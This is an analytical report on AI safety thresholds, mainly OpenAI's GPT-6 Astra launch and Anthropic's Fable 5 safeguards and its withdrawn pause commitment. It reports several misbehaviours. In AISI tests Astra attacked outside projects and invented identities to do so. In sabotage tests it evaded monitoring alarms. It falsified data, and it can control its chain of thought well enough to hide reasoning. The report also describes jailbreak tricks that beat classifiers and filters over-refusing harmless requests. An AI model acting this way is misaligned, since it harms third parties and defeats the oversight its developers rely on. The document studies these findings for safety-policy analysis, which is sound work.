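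In the result OpenAI publicised most, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had AI attackers write the prompts to get past the defences of earlier GPT models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was likely to do badly on them. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, so Astra's score doesn't just reflect training against the same attacker. The 91.5% covers only the model's own refusals, and the classifiers should catch some of the other 8.5%.

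Cybersecurity was also Astra's weakest area on this test. The model refused 94.7% to 98.3% of the prompts about biology and violence. It is therefore easiest to trick in the one area where OpenAI rates it Critical, perhaps partly because attackers and defenders make similar requests.

Four private companies also tried to find jailbreaks. Unlike ordinary attackers, they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, but none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. This is better evidence than the refusal rate because the testers could adapt their attacks to the safeguards on the finished product.

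OpenAI also restricted who could use Astra's strongest cyber capabilities. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that, at launch, the model would help with defensive tasks such as secure code review, but not with creating exploits. OpenAI gave advanced cyber access first to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to vetted defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that these capabilities could help defenders but, without safeguards, would also make attackers more effective.

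Astra behaves very differently for vetted users. With Daybreak Blue access, its completion rate rises from 2.4% to 92% for proof-of-concept exploits, and from 7.4% to 76.9% for simulated attacks that test a system's defences. For these users, safety depends much more on the vetting and on preventing account theft. OpenAI plans for stolen accounts and requires individual members to turn on stronger account security. It also keeps some limits on the Daybreak Blue version, which fully completed only 3.5% of advanced cyber requests in a separate test.

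OpenAI itself disclosed a more serious weakness in the monitor that reads Astra's reasoning. Astra is much better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI tested this by telling models to follow odd rules while reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) long, Astra followed the rules 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. A model with this much control might also be able to leave out reasoning that would reveal misbehavior.

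In tests where OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage and hide it, the model sometimes kept the company's monitoring system from raising its most urgent alarm. A stricter monitor that could see all of Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI regards monitoring as a second layer and relies mainly on the model being well behaved. It promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is safe, but it did not publish the limit.

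### How well behaved is Astra?

OpenAI bases its claim that Astra is better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, partly on a test inspired by the Hugging Face break-in. The company gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted nearby a tempting target that they had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked the target in 55.4% of runs and Astra did so in none.

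A different test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a less comforting result. AISI placed Astra in simulations of difficult hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the exercise and tried to attack software projects on the internet. Some of its methods were elaborate, such as inventing identities to win the trust of a project's developers. When AISI's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in only 2 of 500 runs.

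Clear instructions evidently help a great deal, but people who set up tests don't always give them. On 28 September, after the release, AISI reported that Astra exceeded its authorised scope more often in simulations than previous OpenAI models. This appears to conflict with the claim that Astra is better at staying within scope, but both results can be correct, because OpenAI's test involved two planted targets inside the exercise, while AISI's involved projects outside it.

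AISI's result is also hard to interpret because Astra often suspects that it is being tested. The result is less alarming if Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation. But AISI pointed out that in real incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted limits.

The same problem weakens the favourable results. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs of one simulated research task, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo, which had three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

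*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, criticised OpenAI for leaving independent findings like AISI's out of its launch announcement. The criticism also applies to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a public summary that lists seven points about the launch but omits AISI's test. OpenAI did report the test in the much longer system card, where a determined reader could find it, but it gave the good news far more prominence.

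### Did OpenAI follow the halt rule?

The halt rule barred further development of a Critical model until OpenAI had specified safeguards that met the Critical standard, but OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. Between 7 August and 1 September, it paused only the work that did not meet its new controls. Whether this complied with the rule depends on when the duty to halt began and how much work it covered.

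The most lenient reading is that the duty began on 1 September, when OpenAI confirmed the classification. By then the new controls were largely in place, so there was little left to halt. But this reading would let a company keep developing a dangerous model for as long as it took to confirm the classification. It also fits poorly with the framework's separate requirement for extra safeguards on any model that OpenAI merely forecasts will reach Critical.

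On a strict reading, OpenAI broke the rule by not stopping all development on 7 August until a written standard existed. But the rule applies to a model that has the capability, and at that point OpenAI had only failed to rule it out. A complete halt could also have stopped the tests OpenAI needed to find out whether the model had it.

It seems more sensible to read the rule as forbidding any work for which OpenAI had not yet specified adequate controls. OpenAI's actions roughly fit this reading. It even held back the large training run for future versions of Astra, which might not have counted as "further development" in a narrow sense.

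The remaining question is whether OpenAI had specified a Critical standard before it restarted the run on 28 August. It had published some of the requirements ten days earlier. For example, if the monitoring system raised its most serious alarm, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI says its new requirements were in place before the restart, so some kind of internal standard evidently existed by then.

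The public version gives little detail, however, because OpenAI had not added a Critical standard to its framework before Astra needed one. *Path to Astra* comes closest, in a passage calling for safeguards that "robustly prevent" attackers from using the model and that "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI attached no test or pass mark to either phrase, and published the passage four days after the run had restarted.

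OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for the public launch after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. Both had an internal Safeguards Report, but only a summary is public. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart of the large run.

Outsiders could check only parts of this. AISI, Apollo and Irregular tested the model, and the private companies tested the safeguards against misuse. OpenAI published no outside verdict on whether the safeguards together met a Critical standard, and no outside audit of the environment in which it trains its models. A full report would help attackers, which would justify withholding details of the defences from the public but not from an independent auditor.

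In its defence, OpenAI can point out that it gave Astra the highest rating when it could have argued for a lower one, and that it held up valuable work before it had to. It also argues that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but it had turned those safeguards off for the test in which the break-in happened. The halt rule exists because a model can do harm during development, when such safeguards may be off.

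The strongest criticism is that OpenAI had sixteen months to write a Critical standard before any model needed one, but wrote much of it in a few weeks, with a valuable model waiting for release. It then judged for itself that the model met the standard. A company in that position will be tempted to set the standard at whatever it can achieve by the launch date. OpenAI may have resisted, and on the published evidence it probably complied with a sensible reading of the halt rule. To show that it did, it could publish a dated copy of the standard it used on 28 August, with the sensitive parts removed.

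## What honouring a threshold costs

A company that honours a threshold may have to delay its model's release, leave computing power idle and move staff from product work to building safeguards. Once the model is on sale, the company pays to run filters and monitors, irritates customers whose harmless requests the filters block, and turns some customers away. Developers have published exact figures for the filters and a rough one for monitoring, but very few for the rest.

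Nearly all of these figures come from the developers themselves. Customers can see whether a model refuses a harmless question, but outsiders can't check how much computing power a filter uses. Companies also have reasons both to understate and to overstate the figures, because they want customers to think their safeguards are barely noticeable and regulators to think they have spent heavily on them.

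### Misuse filters became cheap

The best-documented cost comes from the classifiers Anthropic developed for models over its biological threshold. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood 183 attackers for an estimated 3,000 hours, but refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing power to be practical. An improved version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests, but added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of conversations. The accompanying paper, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), attributes part of the saving in computing power to building the classifiers on a smaller model.

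Within a year, Anthropic's researchers had found a much cheaper design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The old system used one classifier for questions and another for answers. Attackers got past it by scattering a harmful question through computer code or having the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals. A single classifier that read the question and answer together was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run.

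The researchers then used a classifier that needs little compute to screen every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of the total, to a better classifier. Finally, they replaced the first classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes while it writes. The probe takes almost no compute to run and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier.

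| System | Computing cost (original = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final filter uses roughly 1% of the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7%. The table is consistent with this, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%. The filter also became harder to break, and testers who attacked it for more than 1,700 hours found no universal jailbreak.

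Refusals probably fell by much less than the 87% Anthropic reports (from 0.38% to 0.05%). The 0.38% represents about 19 conversations out of 5,000, which Anthropic said was not statistically significant. The table has a better comparison, a drop of about a third from 0.073% to 0.050%. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one, so the last round of savings may have led to a few more refusals.

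### Broader filters and more false alarms

Those filters had to recognise one narrow subject, but the ones Anthropic launched with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 covered much of cybersecurity and nearly all of biology and chemistry. When a filter flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests. If each session had 20 requests and the filter flagged 0.05% of requests at random, about 1% of sessions would include a flagged request. To reach 5% of sessions, the filter would have to flag about 0.26% of requests, or about five times as many.

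The blocks also fall unevenly across professions, which an average doesn't show. A biologist might hardly be able to use a model whose filters a lawyer might never notice. Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5 turned away questions about prions, mRNA vaccines and the basic biology of cancer. A researcher at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling found that the filter went off even in sessions containing only "Hello". A developer at exe.dev was using Fable to build a test for language models when it stopped and classed the work as "cyber".

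These complaints are good evidence that the filters made absurd mistakes, but they don't show how often. The Register's report *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* estimated that Anthropic had 18 to 30 million users, enough for even a tiny error rate to produce many complaints. Anthropic did not immediately respond when the reporters asked it to quantify refusals.

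Programmers fared worse in July, after Anthropic added another classifier while the US government was keeping Fable 5 off the market over a reported jailbreak. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to it-daily's *False Positives*, words such as "security", "unsafe" or "hook" in a project's files could be enough to trigger a block or a switch to the older model.

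The biology safeguards improved sooner. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that a retrained classifier had reduced switches to the older model on biology requests by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had known at launch that the original classifier was too broad, but said it accepted more false alarms because waiting for a better one would have delayed the model by "weeks or months".

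Only part of this cost came from honouring a threshold. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy covers cybersecurity. The company had also judged that the underlying model did not cross its threshold for novel weapons, although its older biological protections still required some filtering. Fable 5 is therefore better evidence of the cost of broad safeguards than of the cost of honouring Anthropic's thresholds.

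### Monitoring, paused work and reassigned staff

OpenAI's best figure is its August 2026 estimate that monitoring its models for unauthorised actions used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. The share varied widely between types of work. Classifiers that need little computing power check every token, and automated investigators that need progressively more examine whatever looks suspicious. As with the filters, the total depends heavily on how much the classifiers pass on.

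The 20% overhead applies only to monitored work, so if that work used a quarter of OpenAI's computing power, the overhead would be 5% of the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the share it monitors. A spokesperson said the figure reflected internal research and that OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers. OpenAI also monitors outside customers' use of Astra with tools, but its system card describes the overhead for this only as a "significant compute cost".

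Internal use can still be expensive. OpenAI says that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of model time a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth were using more than $7,000. If monitoring added 20%, it would cost $120 a day for the median researcher and $1,400 for a heavy user. OpenAI's own cost would be lower, since customer prices include a profit margin.

The overhead of monitoring may fall, as it did for Anthropic's filters, which started at a similar percentage. But a filter for weapons questions screens for one kind of content, while OpenAI's monitor has to track a long series of actions and assess whether the model had permission for them. There will be more to check as models work alone for longer.

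Monitoring also interrupts people. Before the launch, OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. If a customer's own software is calling the model, the task stops. That is a serious inconvenience for a business that leaves an agent running overnight, but OpenAI did not say how often it expected this to happen.

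OpenAI didn't give a figure for the work it paused in August either. It said only that tighter security in its research environments had brought "great cost and delays". Staff had to examine each type of work separately before it could resume. Some of the machines used for the paused work may have stayed in use, because OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests, but these were presumably worth less to the company than the work they replaced.

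Anthropic says that in the month before Fable 5's launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cyber safeguards by moving people from other teams. It didn't say how many people this involved or what they had been doing, so outsiders can't estimate what Anthropic gave up.

### What a delay costs

A late release costs roughly the extra profit the new model would have earned each week, multiplied by the weeks of delay, plus the profit lost from customers who leave for good and the cost of any idle computing power.

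Delaying a model costs the company the extra profit that model would have brought in. Customers keep paying for existing models during the delay, and many of the new model's buyers would have switched from an older one. *Behold Mythos!* reported that Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8. Fable's output price was $50 per million tokens, so a customer who switched and used the same number of tokens would bring in an extra $25 per million. If Fable cost Anthropic $10 more per million tokens to run, the extra margin would be $15.

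A shortage of chips reduces the loss further, because a company that delays a new model can sell the same chip time to users of its older models. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it was short enough of chips that it planned to drop the model from its subscription plans after two weeks unless it had enough capacity.

The table shows the calculation for an imaginary company with revenue of $1 billion a week. All the inputs are assumptions, including a 50% margin on every sale gained or lost.

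| | Short delay, weak rivals | Middle case | Long delay, strong rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks lost | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Extra revenue from the new model | 3% | 10% | 25% |
| Extra margin per week | $15 million | $50 million | $125 million |
| Margin lost during the delay | $30 million | $200 million | $1,500 million |
| Margin from customers who leave | None | $130 million (0.5% of revenue for a year) | $1,560 million (3% of revenue for two years) |
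| Idle computing power | $10 million | $50 million | $300 million |
| **Total cost** | **$40 million** | **$380 million** | **$3,360 million** |
| Whole revenue over the same weeks | $2,000 million | $4,000 million | $12,000 million |

The total cost is 2% of revenue over the period in the short case, 9.5% in the middle case and 28% in the long case. Counting all revenue as the cost would overstate it in all three cases, but by very different amounts.

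The number of customers who leave matters about as much as the length of the delay. In the long case, lost customers cost the company slightly more than delayed sales do. If no customers left, the total would fall from $3,360 million to $1,800 million. A company can choose how long to wait, but the number of customers it loses depends partly on its rivals.

The calculation also assumes that the next model arrives on its original date. If the delay pushes back every later model, the company also loses some margin on each of them. Holding up a training run can therefore cost more than holding up a finished product, even if nobody outside the company notices at the time.

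Anthropic's choice to launch Fable 5 with clumsy filters looks sensible on these numbers. In the middle case, an eight-week delay would cost $400 million in extra margin alone. Launching immediately with filters that reduced that margin by 5% would cost $20 million over the same period. The filters would have to drive away a lot of customers before waiting became cheaper.

### Costs that engineering can't remove

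Better classifiers can prevent some false alarms. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, to be safe, and calls these its "safety margin". Its August biology update narrowed that margin. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported that Claude Opus 5, released in July, switched to an older model for cybersecurity requests less often than Fable 5 did.

A better classifier helps less when attackers and legitimate customers ask for the same thing. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, need the same exploits as criminals. In a post about Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic said it expected to block penetration testing, bug bounties and exploit development until it had better ways to give access only to people it could trust. After the August update,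 Fable 5 was still unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

The company has to verify who these customers are to win them back. Anthropic has set up a verification programme for life scientists, and OpenAI gives vetted defenders wider access to Astra. Anthropic also requires all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models to be kept for 30 days, so that it can investigate attacks spread over many requests. This retention rule may put off businesses with strict confidentiality rules, however accurate the filters become.

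Protecting a model's weights from a state determined to steal them is the main requirement that developers describe as too expensive to take on alone. Anthropic no longer commits to it. The two companies' accounts of their safeguards don't include a price for it.

The closest figure for this cost is Anthropic's 2025 estimate that ASL-3 security would occupy 5–10% of its employees. For a company with 4,000 employees who each cost $500,000 a year, that would be $100 million to $200 million a year, though the company would have employed many of those people anyway. Protection against states that specifically targeted the company would cost more, because ASL-3 did not cover them.

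Much of the extra cost would probably come from slower work. OpenAI's August measures, which isolated networks, removed shared services and reduced standing access to its systems, give some idea of the disruption. Strict protection of the weights would probably require similar measures wherever a company keeps a copy, including data centres that serve customers. This is harder for Anthropic because it sells Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly.

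Engineering can reduce these costs too, for instance by automating security tests. But a state can respond to better defences by spending more on the attack, so a developer may have to keep improving its defences just to stay as safe as before. When a developer calls state-level security unaffordable, it may mean that it doesn't have the money, or that it won't spend the money while its rivals don't.

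### What the company gets back

Safeguards can also bring in revenue. Anthropic said its filters made a general release of Fable 5 possible, whereas it had previously offered a model of similar ability only to selected defenders and infrastructure companies. If it would otherwise not have released Fable 5 generally, the revenue from ordinary customers should be counted against the cost of the safeguards.

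The restricted version, Claude Mythos Preview, was itself a paid product. When Anthropic offered it to those selected organisations in April, it cost more than twice as much per token as Fable 5 did in June. Defenders had good reason to buy it, because they could look for flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable tool. But the high price may also have reflected the cost of running the model, and a few dozen or even a few hundred buyers can't replace a mass market. Limiting access also hurts some defenders. Axios reported that OpenAI had acknowledged its limits on Astra would prevent some organisations from fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

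Avoided incidents are harder to value. Constantin reported that OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI then lost two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models. If monitoring takes a fifth of the computing power available for such work, it uses the equivalent of about ten weeks of that work a year. On that comparison alone, monitoring would have to prevent about five such pauses a year to save as much training as it displaces. The case for monitoring is much stronger once OpenAI counts lawsuits, lost customers and the chance of a far worse incident, but it can only guess at those.

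Honouring a threshold may earn customers' trust, but the way a company applies its safeguards can also damage that trust. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with hidden limits that worsened its answers to some requests about building advanced AI, although the company had not declared its AI R&D threshold met. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that losing access in this "under the table fashion" was appalling. Anthropic said in an apology, reproduced by Willison (2026), that hiding the safeguards had let it launch quickly with very few false alarms, because users could not easily probe them. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to tell users whenever a safeguard sent their request to the older model.

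## Competition and the withdrawal of Anthropic's pause commitment

A pause is the most expensive measure a threshold can trigger. Anthropic's commitment to pause if its safeguards weren't ready stood for 29 months. The company withdrew it on 24 February 2026 and gave competition as the main reason.

### What Anthropic promised

In the first edition of its policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay new models whenever it could build them sooner than it could meet their safety requirements. It used "scaling" to mean making models more capable, whether with more computing power or better algorithms. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two.

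Anthropic also measured a model's danger against a baseline that excluded other companies' language models, because including them could start a "race to the bottom". Under this approach, a catastrophic risk from a rival's model would not make the same risk acceptable in Anthropic's.

According to GovAI, the one narrow exception was that Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a "clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it.

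Anthropic promoted the pause commitment in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government. It called the commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy, which it said it was adopting "unilaterally", but didn't mention the emergency exception. It hoped that other developers would adopt similar rules and start a "race to the top", in which a company had to solve safety problems before it could build its next model.

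The second edition, in October 2024, had a much broader competitor clause, which remained in a footnote in May 2025. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Its reasoning was that its own model would then add little to the total risk. If it used the clause, Anthropic said it would acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

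This made the promise conditional, but a reader could easily have missed that. In the same edition, Anthropic promised to develop and rehearse procedures for pausing training. It also wrote that the required safeguards were achievable with enough investment and planning.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a comparable clause. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable protections. It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to show that they are.

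These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's were. OpenAI can't relax its safeguards just because it predicts that a rival will behave badly, and it must keep them more protective than the rival's. But if the rival has almost no safeguards, that second requirement is easy to meet, and the decision depends mostly on OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. A careless rival could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient, and OpenAI would not have to disclose this, because the framework requires a public announcement only when OpenAI formally lowers its requirements.

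### What version 3.0 changed

In version 3.0 Anthropic separated its own plans, which it would carry out regardless of its rivals, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The plans include keeping its ASL-3 protections and publishing more about its risks. The recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. They now include security strong enough to stop well-resourced states, roughly level 4 on RAND's scale.

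GovAI points out that Anthropic gave up its promise of stronger protections later, but did not lower any it already had. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict requirements and could relax them if rivals were lax. It now begins with weaker requirements and tightens them if rivals are careful or far behind.

That change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Before February 2026, such uncertainty favoured keeping its safeguards, because it needed a reason to lower them. Now it favours going ahead, because Anthropic has to delay only if it has strong evidence about its rivals. The old competitor clause also applied only if a rival had reached the threshold or was about to, whereas version 3.0 allows Anthropic to reach it first.

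Anthropic added two forms of disclosure to make up for this. The first is the Risk Report, which covers public models and some internal ones. In it, Anthropic must explain why the benefits of its models justify their risks and acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If Anthropic considers industry-wide risk high and partly relies on its models' marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

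Anthropic could therefore tell the public in a Risk Report that the industry is creating an unacceptable danger and that the company will continue anyway. Such a report would be more candid than a system card, but GovAI doubts that it would cause anything like the public reaction to a pause.

The other addition is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to fund "moonshot" research into protecting models from the world's best-equipped attackers. Anthropic does not regard the goals as hard commitments, but it will grade itself on them in public and keep old versions of the roadmap online. It will also try not to weaken goals just because it has missed them. The roadmap is meant to keep some of the pressure that the old policy put on teams to finish difficult safety work, without the threat of a pause.

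### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix to version 3.0 contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those over the AI R&D threshold.

If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

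If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection. It will delay its own highly capable models until it can do so.

Anthropic's third commitment is to make a significant effort to match any individual safeguard a competitor adopts that is significantly better than its own, if it could do so at similar or lower cost. It won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

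In the most likely situation, which falls between the first two commitments, several developers are close together and at least one has weak safeguards or hasn't shown what safeguards it has. Anthropic then has neither a clear lead nor strong evidence that everyone else is careful, so it has no duty to delay. Neither commitment covers a model that crosses only a weapons threshold. When Anthropic declared its AI R&D threshold met in November, it arguably satisfied half of the first condition, but OpenAI had already released Astra, and Anthropic would have struggled to show that no competitor was close.

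On 2 April 2026 Anthropic added that the appendix does not prevent it from pausing in other cases, and it described the April changes as mostly clarifications. In the current edition Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer even where none of the three commitments applies. That is useful as a statement of intent, but an outsider could never show that Anthropic had broken it, because a company can consider a pause and decide against it.

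### The argument as a game

Anthropic calls its difficulty a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if they all acted, but each has a reason not to act alone. Anthropic gives no numbers, but a simple game with two developers illustrates this.

Suppose a cautious developer and its rival are each about to build a dangerous model. Each can pause until its safeguards are ready or go ahead. The invented scores below combine profit with how much each company cares about avoiding a catastrophe. The cautious developer's score comes first.

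| | Rival pauses | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Cautious developer pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Cautious developer goes ahead** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival pauses, the cautious developer scores 4 by going ahead and 3 by pausing. If the rival goes ahead, those scores fall to 1 and 0. Going ahead is better for each developer whatever the other does, so both go ahead and score 1, although each would have scored 3 if both had paused.

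A believable promise to pause only if the rival also pauses is more useful than a promise to pause whatever happens. Under the conditional promise, the rival scores 3 by pausing and 1 by going ahead, so it should pause. An unconditional promise doesn't solve the problem, because the rival can go ahead and score 4. The second commitment in Anthropic's appendix is roughly a conditional promise of this kind.

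But Anthropic and the rival must each be able to see what the other is doing. The commitment also requires good behaviour from *all* relevant competitors, so one holdout releases Anthropic from it. If every developer adopted the same clause, each could wait for the others to move first.

### When a lone pause makes the world safer

The scores explain why a company might not want to pause alone. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that a lone pause could leave the world less safe. Whether a lone pause would do so depends on how the risks from different companies' models combine.

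Suppose one company's dangerous model creates a 2% chance of catastrophe if it lacks adequate safeguards, and that a pause gives the company time to eliminate this risk. The table shows the approximate total chance of catastrophe in three cases.

| | Neither pauses | Only the cautious developer pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model is a separate danger | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| Attackers need only one unprotected model | 2% | 2% | 0% |
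| Attackers need only one, and the rival becomes more dangerous when it leads | 2% | 2.5% | 0% |

The first case applies to a misaligned system that sabotages its developer. Each company's system could cause its own disaster, so a pause by one company halves the total risk. The second case applies to a terrorist seeking help with a weapon. If the terrorist can get that help from the rival's model, the cautious developer's pause changes who leads the industry without making anyone safer.

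In the third case, the cautious developer's research and influence had been keeping the rival's risk down. Once the cautious developer falls behind, the rival's risk rises by half a percentage point, and the pause does harm. In the first case, the pause would still reduce total risk from 4% to 2.5% even with the same half-point increase.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, relied on something like the second case when he defended the change in TIME. He described a situation in which others go ahead and "we're not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's 2026 newsletter article *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). That is plausible for misuse if a rival's model is equally capable and less protected. It is much less plausible for misaligned AI systems, which are a large part of the danger at the AI R&D threshold, where the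 old policy would have required the most from Anthropic.

### The premises behind the argument

Even when attackers need only one unprotected model, the case against pausing alone depends on what rivals would do, how much the leading developer's safety work matters, and how long its lead is.

Anthropic assumes that its rivals would not follow if it paused. Suppose that, in the third row of the table, a lone pause might persuade the rival to pause too, which would reduce the risk to zero. The pause then lowers the expected risk if the chance of persuading the rival is above 20%, because 80% of 2.5% is 2%, the risk without a pause. So Anthropic doesn't need to be sure that others would follow for a pause to be worthwhile.

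Nobody knows how likely other companies were to follow a pause by Anthropic, because Anthropic never tried one. Eleven other companies copied its idea of a safety framework, which shows that they would follow when doing so required little sacrifice. GovAI thinks a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have spurred others to act. A commenter quoted by Mowshowitz adds that political support for a pause depends partly on developers, who could be telling the public that one is possible and desirable.

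The premise about safety work is stronger for a long pause than a short one. In version 3.0, Anthropic warns that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research if they paused. But Anthropic had earlier told the British government that one advantage of its policy was that a paused company could use its best existing models to develop safeguards for the next ones. That research could continue for some months. After several years, the company would be studying models much weaker than those its rivals were selling, and governments might have stopped asking for its opinion.

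The shorter Anthropic's lead, the more a pause harms its competitive position. If Anthropic is six months ahead and needs four months to finish its safeguards, it can pause and still be in front when it resumes. If it is one month ahead, its rival will lead for the last three months of the pause. This is presumably why Anthropic still promises to delay when it has a clear lead. But Anthropic judges the length of its own lead, and a company that wants to continue development has an incentive to conclude that its lead is short.

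### Karnofsky's defence and GovAI's assessment

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. In Mowshowitz's summary, Karnofsky's defence is that companies don't know enough to choose binding commitments wisely in advance, and that Anthropic had chosen some badly. Karnofsky prefers ambitious goals, and says he has written down the circumstances in which he would support a unilateral pause. He doesn't think Anthropic should slow down merely because it can't prevent the theft of its weights, even at the AI R&D threshold.

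His view depends heavily on politics. He writes that the situation might be different if there were strong and broad support for treating AI like nuclear power, but that there isn't, and he fears that "overreaching" could do harm. According to GovAI, he also stresses how much work the ASL-3 protections took and says that the highest level of security on RAND's scale is not currently possible. If he is right, promising to reach that level before continuing would mean promising to stop indefinitely.

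Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's assessment, at first reacted rather negatively. They worried most that without the pause commitment, Anthropic would be more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Their view improved as they studied the new policy. They had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause, and the competitor clause had made the commitment conditional. They also valued the new reports, especially because these cover models that Anthropic uses only internally.

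They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, which it believed would have left it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the competitor clause, but then it would have had a reason to argue that its model added little risk even when it added a lot. The third option, which they prefer, was to drop the promise openly.

Anthropic had other options, as other parts of GovAI's assessment show. It could have promised a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for its safety goals, or required board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. These promises would have cost much less than a pause, and Anthropic could have kept them whatever its rivals did. GovAI also argues that if competition is the real problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it had by March 2026.

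### Whether cheaper thresholds are more honest

GovAI reports another justification for the version 3.0 rewrite. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could lead to a pause or very costly safeguards. If the company can declare a crossing and keep working, it has less reason to deny one.

Anthropic's November 2026 declaration fits this argument because it required no pause. Under the May 2025 rules, which called for security against state attackers, the company might have found reasons to wait for clearer evidence. But the public learns less from an admission that requires little of the company, because nobody can tell how seriously the company takes it.

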